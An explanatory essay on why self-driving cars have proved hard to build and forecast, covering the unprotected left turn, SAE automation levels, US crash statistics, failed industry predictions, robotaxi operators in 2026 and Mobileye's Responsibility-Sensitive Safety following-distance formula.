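# Self-driving cars and the difficulty of saying what good driving is

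## What is a self-driving car being asked to do?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Some are ordinary cars that hold their lane on a highway while the owner watches the road. Others are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, which companies now run in areas they have chosen within several cities. Trials go back to the 1950s, and throughout the 2010s engineers and executives kept saying that cars able to drive anywhere were a few years away. No company has yet built a car that can drive itself on every road and in all weather.

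One reason, probably a large one, is that nobody has fully stated what the car should do. People learning to drive pick up most of this without anyone spelling it out, but engineers need a specification, meaning a statement of what a system should do that is precise enough to build or test against.

### One left turn

A car in the United States is waiting at a traffic light to turn left. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic also has a green light and has priority. Traffic engineers call this an unprotected left turn. Most adults do it several times a week but would struggle to explain how. In testimony to Congress, Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, divided driving into perception, decisionmaking and execution. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra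 (2017) hoped that machines would eventually do all three better than people. Engineers usually divide the task into five stages, which the software repeats many times a second.

A self-driving car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed, and on many cars a lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Nothing in this data is labeled as a car or a pedestrian yet. The data also has gaps. If a truck is waiting to turn left from the opposite side, the sensors collect nothing from the lane behind it.

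Recognition software then turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a size and a speed, and works out the colour of the light and where the lanes run. The software next predicts what each object may do over the next several seconds. The oncoming car will probably keep going, but it may slow down to turn, and the woman on the kerb may step into the crosswalk that the self-driving car has to cross at the end of its turn. Prediction is complicated because what other road users do depends partly on what the self-driving car does. If it creeps forward, the oncoming driver may brake, or may speed up to get through first.

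The planning software uses these forecasts to compare things the car could do (wait, edge into the intersection, go now) and picks one. Control software converts the chosen path into steering angles and pressure on the brake or accelerator. Some developers train a single neural network to cover several or all of these stages, but the system still has to do the same jobs.

A modest error in estimating an oncoming car's speed can turn a legal manoeuvre into a crash. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the self-driving car must travel 16 metres to clear the oncoming lane and accelerates from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared. That takes four seconds. An oncoming car 80 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), will arrive in 5.3 seconds, which leaves 1.3 seconds to spare. If it is actually travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45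 miles per hour), it arrives in four seconds and the two cars collide. And if the woman on the kerb steps out halfway through the turn, the self-driving car has to stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

Better sensors and predictions would shrink these errors but would not settle whether 1.3 seconds is enough. The oncoming driver might have to brake a little, or might only be annoyed. A driver late for work would go, a driving instructor would wait, and someone with twenty cars queuing behind might do either. Physics does not determine which choice is right, so someone has to decide what the planning software should do.

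### Who is responsible, and where

That answer matters more when no person is there to catch a mistake. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts systems into six levels by how much they rely on a person. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and the car at most gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the person keeps watching. At Level 3 the system monitors the road itself under set conditions, but the person must take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over within those conditions, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to set conditions, but none exists.

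Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes, or does both, while a human must watch and remains responsible. Driverless operation, which starts at Level 4, means driving with no person in the vehicle able or required to take over. Level 3 falls awkwardly between the two. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for highway traffic jams at up to 40 miles per hour, then dropped it in January 2026 in favour of a Level 2 product.

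The levels rank responsibility, though they are easily mistaken for a ranking of skill. A Level 2 system might make our left turn well ninety-nine times in a hundred and still count as driver assistance, because someone has to be ready to take over the other time. A shuttle that drives around a campus at walking pace can be Level 4.

The shuttle does this by having a small "operational design domain", the trade's term for the roads, places, speeds and weather in which a system is allowed to drive itself. The domain is a powerful design choice. A company whose software handles a certain left turn badly can leave that intersection off the map, or send its cars around the block with three right turns. Any claim that a car "can drive itself" is therefore incomplete without a description of the domain.

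Before a company removes the human driver, it tests the car with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits at the wheel ready to intervene. A disengagement is a moment in this testing when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. It doesn't necessarily mean that a crash was coming. Kalra and Paddock describe in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on how to test such vehicles, how developers review these incidents to work out what the car would have done if left alone, and whether it would have hit something. Some disengagements happen only because the safety driver was nervous. Others reveal an edge case, a rare situation that the system's designers or training data did not cover well. At our intersection, that might be a police officer waving traffic through against the light, or a funeral procession that keeps coming after the signal has changed.

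### The human record

Once the safety driver has gone, the obvious comparison is with ordinary human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, keeps the American crash records. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), which covers the most recent full year, reports about 6.18 million crashes recorded by police, 2.42 million people injured and 39,254 killed, over 3,294 billion miles. The crash rate below is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles. The figures have changed very little from the 2013 rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

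| Per 100 million miles | 2013, from Kalra and Paddock | 2024, from NHTSA | Average miles per event, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 190 | 188 | 533,000 |
| People injured | 77 | 74 | 1.4 million |
| People killed | 1.09 | 1.19 | 84 million |

The death rate varied a good deal between those two years and has dropped since. It peaked at 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 36,640 deaths, a rate of 1.10. The latest estimate, from NHTSA's November 2026 press release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*, is 16,750 deaths from January to June, a rate of 1.02. The rate for the whole year will probably be higher, because the second half is usually worse. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters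 and 1.15 in each of the last two.

Deaths are the best-counted part of this record. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, and Kalra and Paddock gave 382 crashes and 103 injuries per 100 million miles as possibly truer figures for 2013. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American safety organisation, counts about 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, or just under 400 per 100 million miles. The human rate for small crashes could therefore be double the official one, and comparing every scrape of a closely monitored robot taxi with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers will make the taxi look worse than it is.

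According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), the average licensed driver covered 13,735 miles in 2024. At that pace, one person would need about 6,100 years to drive the 84 million miles driven per traffic death. A survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found a lower average of 30.1 miles a day, at which it would take about 7,600 years.

One driver's chance of being in a crash is higher than the table suggests, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The NSC's summary of the federal data lists 10.9 million drivers in the 6.18 million police-reported crashes. Over sixty years of driving, that averages between two and three reported crashes for each of the 240 million licensed drivers. Each driver averages less than one crash in which someone is hurt, and roughly one driver in seventy will be in a fatal crash. These are crude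 averages that assume the 2024 rates hold for sixty years, but the orders of magnitude are sound enough.

A driver twice as likely as average to be in a fatal crash would still have about a 97% chance of never being in one over a lifetime of driving. Nobody can therefore judge a driver's risk of a fatal crash from that driver's history, and estimating the risk for a self-driving system takes data from a very large fleet.

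The average also mixes very different drivers. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths came in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, and 29 percent in crashes where someone was speeding. Of the car, van and pickup occupants who died and whose seat belt use was known, 48 percent were unbelted, which has nothing to do with how anyone drove. State estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so serious comparisons use local roads. "As safe as a human" could mean as safe as the national average or as safe as a sober, attentive adult in the same town, and the second is a much harder standard.

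### Three ways of saying what good driving is

States have never had to define good driving in order to license people. Kalra testified that a road test checks a specific set of skills in regular traffic, and that passing it does not prove someone will be a safe driver. People accept the test anyway, probably because the examiner can assume a lot about a human driver. A seventeen-year-old who can manage a left turn also knows that a ball rolling into the street may have a child behind it. The examiner cannot assume such knowledge in a machine, and Kalra thought a road test could show that an autonomous vehicle had basic skills but could not assess its safety.

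That leaves engineers to state the standard some other way, and they have tried three.

Engineers can write a rule for each decision. For a turn across oncoming traffic, the rule might be to go only if every oncoming vehicle is at least six seconds away and the crosswalk is empty. Such a rule gives an immediate answer that an engineer can inspect and a court could read. If an oncoming car is 5.3 seconds away, the self-driving car waits. On a busy afternoon, though, a six-second gap may never come. Human drivers handle this by edging into the intersection and finishing the turn as the light changes. For the car to do the same, someone has to write a rule for edging forward and another for when edging becomes blocking the intersection.

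Engineers can also train a system to copy human drivers, using recordings of many thousands of left turns. This method, called imitation learning, too produces an answer on the spot, and the system picks up the edging without anyone having to describe it. But the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. A driver who went with 1.3 seconds to spare may have caught the other driver's eye, or may have been careless and lucky, and the two can look the same in the data. Engineers also have to decide whose driving to copy, since the national average includes bad drivers.

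The third way is to set an acceptable rate of bad outcomes over many miles, without judging individual decisions. Kalra and Paddock framed safety this way, as a count of failures per 100 million miles to compare with the human figure. This is a natural choice because the public mostly cares about outcomes. Kalra told Congress that there was no consensus on what the number should be. She said that some would insist on near perfection, and that some policymakers might even accept cars worse than human drivers for a while if early use made the cars improve faster. She thought it sensible to allow cars on the road once they were judged safer than the average human driver. Once someone has picked a number, the standard is easy to state. For example, "fewer than one death per 100 million miles" would be slightly better than the American rate for the first half of 2026.

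Now take that target back to the intersection, with the oncoming car 80 metres away. Should the car go?

One could try to convert the target into a risk limit for each turn. Suppose a car makes one unprotected left turn every two miles, and all the deaths happen on those turns. A hundred million miles then contains 50 million turns, so the target allows at most one fatal turn in 50 million. To apply this limit, the planning software would have to use a few seconds of sensor readings to distinguish a turn with a one-in-50-million chance of killing someone from a turn with a one-in-5-million chance, which is ten times too dangerous. Hardly anyone could check such an estimate, because even at the higher risk there would be only one death every 5 million turns, on average.

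Both sensible and silly driving can meet the target. A car that never moves off at a green light will kill nobody. A fleet that barges through every gap and relies on other people to brake might also meet the target, as long as those people keep braking. Nearly all turns end without a crash, and in those the outcome is the same whether the decision was good or bad. The target can be used to judge a whole fleet after many millions of miles, but the choice between going and waiting still has to come from a rule that someone wrote or from examples that someone collected.

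## What was promised, what arrived, and why were the forecasts wrong?

In 1940 the designer Norman Bel Geddes, who had created General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair, predicted that cars would drive themselves on American highways by 1960. In 1957 the electronics company RCA guided a car using circuits buried in a Nebraska road, and a commercial version was expected in 1975. These schemes put much of the equipment in the road. Cars that navigate with cameras and computers came later, and some of their early drives still sound impressive.

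### Long drives and desert races

In 1994 Ernst Dickmanns of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, working with Daimler-Benz, tested two self-driving cars on a three-lane motorway near Paris. They covered more than 620 miles in ordinary traffic at up to 81 miles per hour, changing lanes and overtaking with some human help. A year later his team took a Mercedes S-Class about 1,000 miles between Munich and Denmark. The car drove 95% of the distance itself, exceeded 109 miles per hour and once went 98 miles without help. On average, though, a person had to step in every 5.6 miles.

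Also in 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode in a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego, a trip they called "No Hands Across America". Software steered for all but about 50 of the 2,850 miles, or 98.2% of the way. The researchers worked the accelerator and brake themselves, mainly for safety, so by today's definitions this was a Level 1 system.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then organised races for vehicles with nobody aboard. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest finish on a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No team finished, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and the winner, from Stanford University, took just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place on a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey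 traffic law for 60 miles among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished, with Carnegie Mellon first. The organisers kept pedestrians off the course, but going from seven miles of desert to simulated city traffic in under four years was remarkable progress.

Google hired several people from these teams and started its own project in January 2009. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the engineers a target of having a car drive ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without any human intervention. The engineers could practise a route and try again after a failed run. They finished all ten by the autumn of 2010.

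### From test cars to taxis

The public had to wait another ten years to use the result. In 2015 a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals carried a blind man, alone, through Austin, Texas. In December 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began testing with an empty driver's seat near Phoenix, Arizona, in late 2017 and opened a taxi service there a year later, mostly with safety drivers. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of Phoenix's suburbs.

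Investors were enthusiastic by then. Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors had bought in 2016, raised more than $2 billion in January 2021 at a valuation of $30 billion. Waymo raised $2.5 billion that June, and several developers of self-driving trucks went public. The mood changed within about a year. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly funded, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

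Cruise lasted longer. It began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the taxi service, stopped funding it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

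The competition was mostly Waymo, which had meanwhile opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Investors came back too. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, several times what it and Cruise had raised at the height of the 2021 boom.

### Ten forecasts

The forecasts below are among the best known. They aren't a fair sample, because people remember confident predictions that failed.

| Date and speaker | Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
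|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Sergey Brin, Google | "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | 2017 | Volunteers near Phoenix rode with a safety driver; Waymo had just begun tests with an empty driver's seat |
| August 2013, Nissan | "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance only |
| October 2015, Elon Musk, Tesla | "full autonomy in about three years, maybe a bit sooner" | 2018 | Tesla sold driver assistance only |
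| August 2016, Ford | A "high-volume" Level 4 car in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Argo AI's cars carried passengers in Miami with safety drivers |
| September 2016, John Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous cars to "account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft rides; Lyft had sold its self-driving division |
| October 2016, Musk | A Tesla to cross the US "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla had shown no such drive |
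| November 2017, General Motors | Driverless taxis at large scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise had postponed its launch |
| March 2018, Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for about a million trips a day | 2022 | Waymo had hundreds of cars, and a public driverless service around Phoenix |
| April 2019, Musk | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis |
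| July 2025, Musk | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Public rides in Austin still had a Tesla employee aboard |

How wrong these forecasts look depends on how much of the road network each speaker meant. "Driverless somewhere" means that the public can ride in a car with no human driver inside some operating domain, however small. Waymo achieved this in 2020. "Driverless everywhere" means that a car can go wherever a competent person could drive it, which nobody has achieved.

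Brin's forecast required only that driverless cars operate somewhere, and it came true about three years late. Cruise also started about three years later than General Motors forecast, and it never reached the promised scale. Ford forecast a commercial Level 4 taxi service for 2021. One did exist that year, but it was small and belonged to Waymo. Musk's earlier forecasts clearly meant cars that could operate without a driver almost everywhere, and the one from 2015 is now eight years overdue. Lyft's forecast that most of its rides across the country would be driverless required nearly as much, because a few convenient districts could not supply that many rides.

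Waymo had expected its Jaguars to be able to provide a million trips a day by 2022. In June 2026 the company was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. That is a large taxi business, but it is 7% of the forecast.

Most of the forecasters named a year but didn't say where or under what conditions the cars would drive themselves. Their defenders can therefore reasonably point to Phoenix in 2020, and their critics to the rest of the world.

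### The operators in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. By early September it had opened to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in August it had about 4,000 vehicles. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), but in November it suspended freeway rides nationwide after an order from California.

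The best public data come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, put Waymo's rides there at about 357,000 a week in September. From July to September, 47.9% of its miles in the state had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars have no driver, but Waymo relies on remote assistance staff, who respond to automated queries from a vehicle or suggest a path without steering it continuously. They helped stopped cars nearly 162,000 times in California that quarter, or about once every 200 miles.

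Tesla is much further along than it was a year ago, though it is hard to say how far. It launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Early in 2026, a crowd-sourced tracker found at most eight cars there running without a monitor, and then only four (Jalopnik, *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, 2026). By August, all of Tesla's Austin rides appeared to be unsupervised (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). In September, the company claimed its first million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

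On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not made clear whether this included supervised driving. If the total excludes supervised driving, the fleet must have covered nine million miles in three months. That is about 77 miles a day for each of the roughly 1,300 vehicles the tracker now lists, which is plausible for a taxi, but the fleet was smaller for much of that time. The total includes miles driven by the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which now carries the public in Austin and Dallas.

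Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, subject to approval. A month before that deadline, most of its robotaxis were in Texas and Florida. Those two states hold about a sixth of the country's population, and Tesla serves only parts of them.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a small shuttle with facing seats and no driver's controls. By the end of July 2026 it was giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, and federal regulators had just cleared it to charge fares. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) gave 10 August as the earliest date for paid trips in Las Vegas. The permission covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and California also requires state permits. Zoox says it has carried more than 500,000 riders,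 according to Qazinform's *Amazon's Zoox wins approval to launch paid robotaxi service in U.S* (2026).

The Chinese operators are close to Waymo in size. Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 250,000 a week. By October it was in 30 cities, according to Baidu (2026), but that count includes places where it is only testing. In London, for example, Baidu says it started in July with safety operators on board. Similarly, only about 240 million of the 350 million autonomous kilometres that Baidu reported in August were fully driverless.

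Pony AI, another Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. Its finance chief told investors that it was aiming for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). Outside China, Apollo Go runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, and Pony AI has begun driverless test rides with invited passengers in Zagreb.

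### Why a good ride is weak evidence

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's computer vision team, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars, a trip arranged by a friend on the project. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he recalled the drive as essentially perfect. He thought then that the technology was very close. The public had to wait another six years for a driverless ride in Phoenix's suburbs, and longer in Palo Alto.

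A short ride could mislead an expert about how reliable a self-driving car is. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average, at random. The chance that it completes a 20-mile ride without one is e^(−20/1000), or about 98%. If the car averages one serious mistake every 300,000 miles, the chance is 99.99%. A passenger will almost certainly have a perfect ride in either car, and can't tell from the ride which car it was. Even a car that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles on average will give a perfect ride about four times in five.

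The evidence is weaker still because the developers chose the routes. Motorways have no crosswalks or oncoming traffic, so both 1995 trips avoided many of the hardest parts of driving. Google's ten routes were more varied, but the engineers could prepare for each one and needed to succeed only once. A taxi has to drive wherever its customers want to go, in that day's traffic.

### From 98% to a human standard

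The 98.2% from 1995 was further from finished than it sounds, as a comparison with human crashes shows. American drivers were involved in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, or one per vehicle about every 300,000 miles, and the 2024 figures give the same result. This distance is shorter than the 533,000 miles between crashes because the rate counts every vehicle in a crash.

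You can't tell how often the software failed from the share of the trip it drove. The 50 miles of manual steering might have been one long stretch or hundreds of short ones. Suppose the researchers took the wheel 50 times, for a mile each. That is one takeover every 57 miles, and to get from 57 miles to 300,000, the software would have to fail about 5,000 times less often. For Dickmanns's car, which went 5.6 miles between interventions, the factor is over 50,000.

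This comparison is too harsh, because most takeovers don't prevent a crash. If only one in a hundred did, the factors would fall to about 50 and 500. Even then, a machine that appears to be 98% finished would need a huge improvement. The percentage is also misleading commercially, because a taxi that needs a driver for 2% of a trip has to carry one for the whole trip.

Engineers often describe reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each added nine means a tenth as many failures. Karpathy told Patel that every nine takes about the same amount of work, and that in his five years at Tesla the team got through perhaps two or three. If he is right, a team can cut its failures by 90% and still have most of the work left to do.

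His estimate implies a rough timetable. A factor of 5,000 is 3.7 nines, which would take six to nine years at Tesla's pace. Matching the human rate of one death per 84 million miles takes another 2.4 nines, or four to six more years. So a well-funded team starting from the 1995 standard might have expected to need ten to fifteen years. Google took eleven years to go from its first work to a public driverless service. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculation combines one man's recollection with several different kinds of failure, but someone who had done it in 2012 would have made a better forecast than most of the people in the table.

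Google's test records allow a partial check of whether each nine takes the same amount of work. In its first report to California, covering 2014 and 2015, its cars averaged about 1,200 miles between reportable disengagements. In the 2018 report the figure was about 11,000, so one nine, a tenfold improvement, took roughly three years. The figure rose to about 30,000 miles in 2020 and dropped to 8,000 in 2021, probably because Waymo was testing more in the dense streets of San Francisco. Companies had a lot of discretion over which disengagements to report, so these numbers can't establish that every nine takes the same work. The 2021 drop does suggest that reliability gained in one set of driving conditions doesn't fully carry over to another.

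Some forecasts were wrong even though the forecaster knew that the cars had to be extremely reliable. In 2017 Musk said that working 99.9% of the time would not be good enough, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. In the same answer he predicted that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

### Money, regulation and cost

One reason is that early dates were useful to the people who gave them. General Motors announced its 2019 target in a presentation to investors. Tesla has sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and customers who bought it in advance paid for a capability that Tesla said was coming. Missing a date also had few legal consequences. When investors sued Tesla over such statements, a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate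 puffery", or optimism too vague to count as a promise.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because some of these companies bet heavily on their own forecasts. General Motors would hardly have put more than $10 billion into Cruise if its executives had privately expected to wait until the 2030s. Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, and that sounds like an honest mistake. The public probably heard more of the ambitious forecasts because an engineer who expected driverless taxis in a few suburbs after 2020 was unlikely to make the news.

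Musk often added that regulators might cause delays. In Texas, however, a 2017 state law allowed companies to run cars with nobody inside, and cities could not forbid it. Austin still had no public driverless taxis until Cruise introduced them in late 2022, and Tesla's came later still. For most of that time, the companies had permission to run driverless cars but did not have one that was ready.

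Regulation has affected where companies operate and what they can build. Waymo started in Arizona, which had looser requirements than California, and Tesla has concentrated in Texas and Florida for a similar reason. Federal standards also assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports that Cruise applied for an exemption for a shuttle without them and never received it. These rules delayed some vehicles, but Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels, as did the Teslas that Musk expected to drive themselves by 2018.

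Cost explains the slow spread after 2020 better than it explains the missed dates before then. Google initially paid about $75,000 for the lidar on each car, but Waymo cut that by roughly 90% in 2017 by making its own, and money was plentiful when most of the forecast dates arrived. Growth has been harder to fund. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI a few months after it started running cars without safety drivers for its own employees. Pony AI's revenue grew by 75% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $44.6 million, yet its operating loss for the quarter was $68.7 million, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Companies need cars, depots and staff in each new city before they earn anything there, and no passenger pays directly for the miles Waymo's cars drive empty in California.

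The demonstrations and the difficulty of adding each further nine of reliability explain most of the error in forecasts of when driverless taxis would first appear. Cost and the work of making the cars reliable in each new place matter more in explaining why the taxis are still limited to certain cities.

### People who expected a longer wait

Some forecasters did better, usually because they considered the first service separately from the general product. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told an audience in March 2016 that estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that both were partly right. He meant that the cars would arrive first in places with easy roads and good weather. Waymo's suburban service came four and a half years later in dry, sunny Phoenix, and the thirty-year estimate runs to 2046.

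Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said in January 2017 that no company was close to Level 5. That was true then and still is. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on automated driving for decades, was more pessimistic. In *The Truth about "Self-Driving" Cars* (2016), he thought that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075 or shortly before.

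In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks forecast a restricted driverless taxi service in one major US city no earlier than the early 2020s, and services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo's Phoenix service came slightly before his first date, if suburbs count as a major city, and Waymo was operating in ten metropolitan areas by June 2026. A "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than a single year because it stays correct however late the service arrives, but Brooks was much closer than the companies that were spending billions.

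Pessimists made mistakes too. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek published Max Chafkin's *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. Less than four years later Waymo was giving half a million rides a week.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They argued that the turn involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the set of rules that would reproduce what a driver does. Google's cars were driving on city streets within about six years. Levy and Murnane had underestimated the machines, but a car that makes the turn doesn't settle whether anyone could write those rules.

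## Can good driving be written down as rules or a formula?

Traffic law is a natural place to look for a specification of good driving, because legislatures have been writing rules for drivers for more than a century. An engineer could easily use some of these rules, such as numerical speed limits. But many of the most important ones require judgement. California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", considering the speed, the traffic and the condition of the road. It also requires a driver turning left to yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be a hazard during the turn. The Code gives no distance or time for either rule.

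Some traffic laws are deliberately vague because no legislature could list every combination of speed, weather and traffic. A gap of 20 metres is generous in slow traffic but reckless on an icy highway. Police officers and courts decide how the law applies afterwards, when they know what happened, but a self-driving car's planning software has to calculate a safe gap beforehand, several times a second.

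Drivers also break exact rules, and other people would think less of them if they didn't. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in the only lane on our side of a solid line. Most drivers check for oncoming traffic, cross the line and go around. A car that never crossed a solid line would wait until the truck left, with a growing queue behind it. Britain's Highway Code makes an exception that lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if that is necessary and the road is clear. An engineer then has to define "necessary" and "clear". Crossing may be necessary if the truck has broken down, but not if it will move off in ten seconds.

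Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Many American states require drivers to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist, but on a narrow road with a solid centre line, a driver may have to cross the line to do so. The strictly legal choice is to follow the cyclist, perhaps for miles. Similarly, a driver waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind is supposed to make way and also to stay out of the intersection. People usually decide which rule matters more without much trouble, but traffic codes rarely rank their rules.

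### A formula for following distance

The best-known attempt to replace "reasonable" with mathematics came from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They began with a car on a busy highway with vehicles on every side. Its driver cannot rule out a crash, because any of those vehicles might swerve into the car, and the only way to avoid such positions is to leave the car parked.

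RSS therefore aims only for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. This is a version of the "duty of care" in the law of civil wrongs, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduced it to five rules. A driver should not run into the car in front, and should not cut in recklessly. A driver who has the right of way should not force their way through if someone else fails to yield. Drivers should be careful where they can't see far. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another one must do so.

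They then turned the rules into equations. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2f

or zero, if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case within certain limits. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate f. The rear car takes a time t to respond, and may even be accelerating at a rate a while it does so. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

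Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the response time is half a second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared before it brakes, and the front car brakes at 8. During the half second, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 55 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4, the required gap drops to 22 metres.

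So changing one assumption nearly halves the "safe" distance. It also affects how much traffic the road can carry. If cars are five metres long, a lane moving at this speed carries about 1,600 vehicles an hour with 40-metre gaps and about 2,700 with 22-metre gaps. In dense traffic, other drivers will tend to move into a 40-metre gap, and the self-driving car then has to drop back to restore the gap.

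Physics gives the stopping distances only after someone has chosen the braking rates. By setting b, a company commits to how hard its car will brake when it has to, and it might choose a low rate to spare its passengers or to allow for a wet road. The rate f is a guess about how hard a stranger's car in front might brake, and if that car brakes harder, the guarantee no longer holds. Setting f extremely high doesn't solve the problem, because the rear car must then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, which means a gap of 65 metres in our example, with b at 4.

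The choice of numbers also matters at an intersection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that at a T-junction, a car without priority should be able to pull out as long as the car with priority can stop in time. Suppose we apply that condition to the earlier unprotected left turn, where the oncoming car is 80 metres away at 20 metres per second and the two cars collide if nobody brakes. If the oncoming driver responds in half a second, accelerating and braking at the rates above, the oncoming car needs 65 metres to stop, so the turn is acceptable. If the driver takes a full second, the oncoming car needs about 82 metres, so the turn is not acceptable. The answer depends on what we assume about the reflexes of an unfamiliar driver.

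Defenders of RSS can fairly reply that human drivers make the same assumptions every time they follow another car, but nobody can inspect them. RSS states its assumptions as a short list of numbers that everyone can see and argue about. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values early, so that every company would use the same ones. The values could differ for wet roads, or for self-driving cars that react faster than people.

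*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following the model do not collide along their direction of travel. The original paper extended the argument to several lanes, showing that there are no collisions if every car on the road obeys the rules and all the lanes have the same shape.

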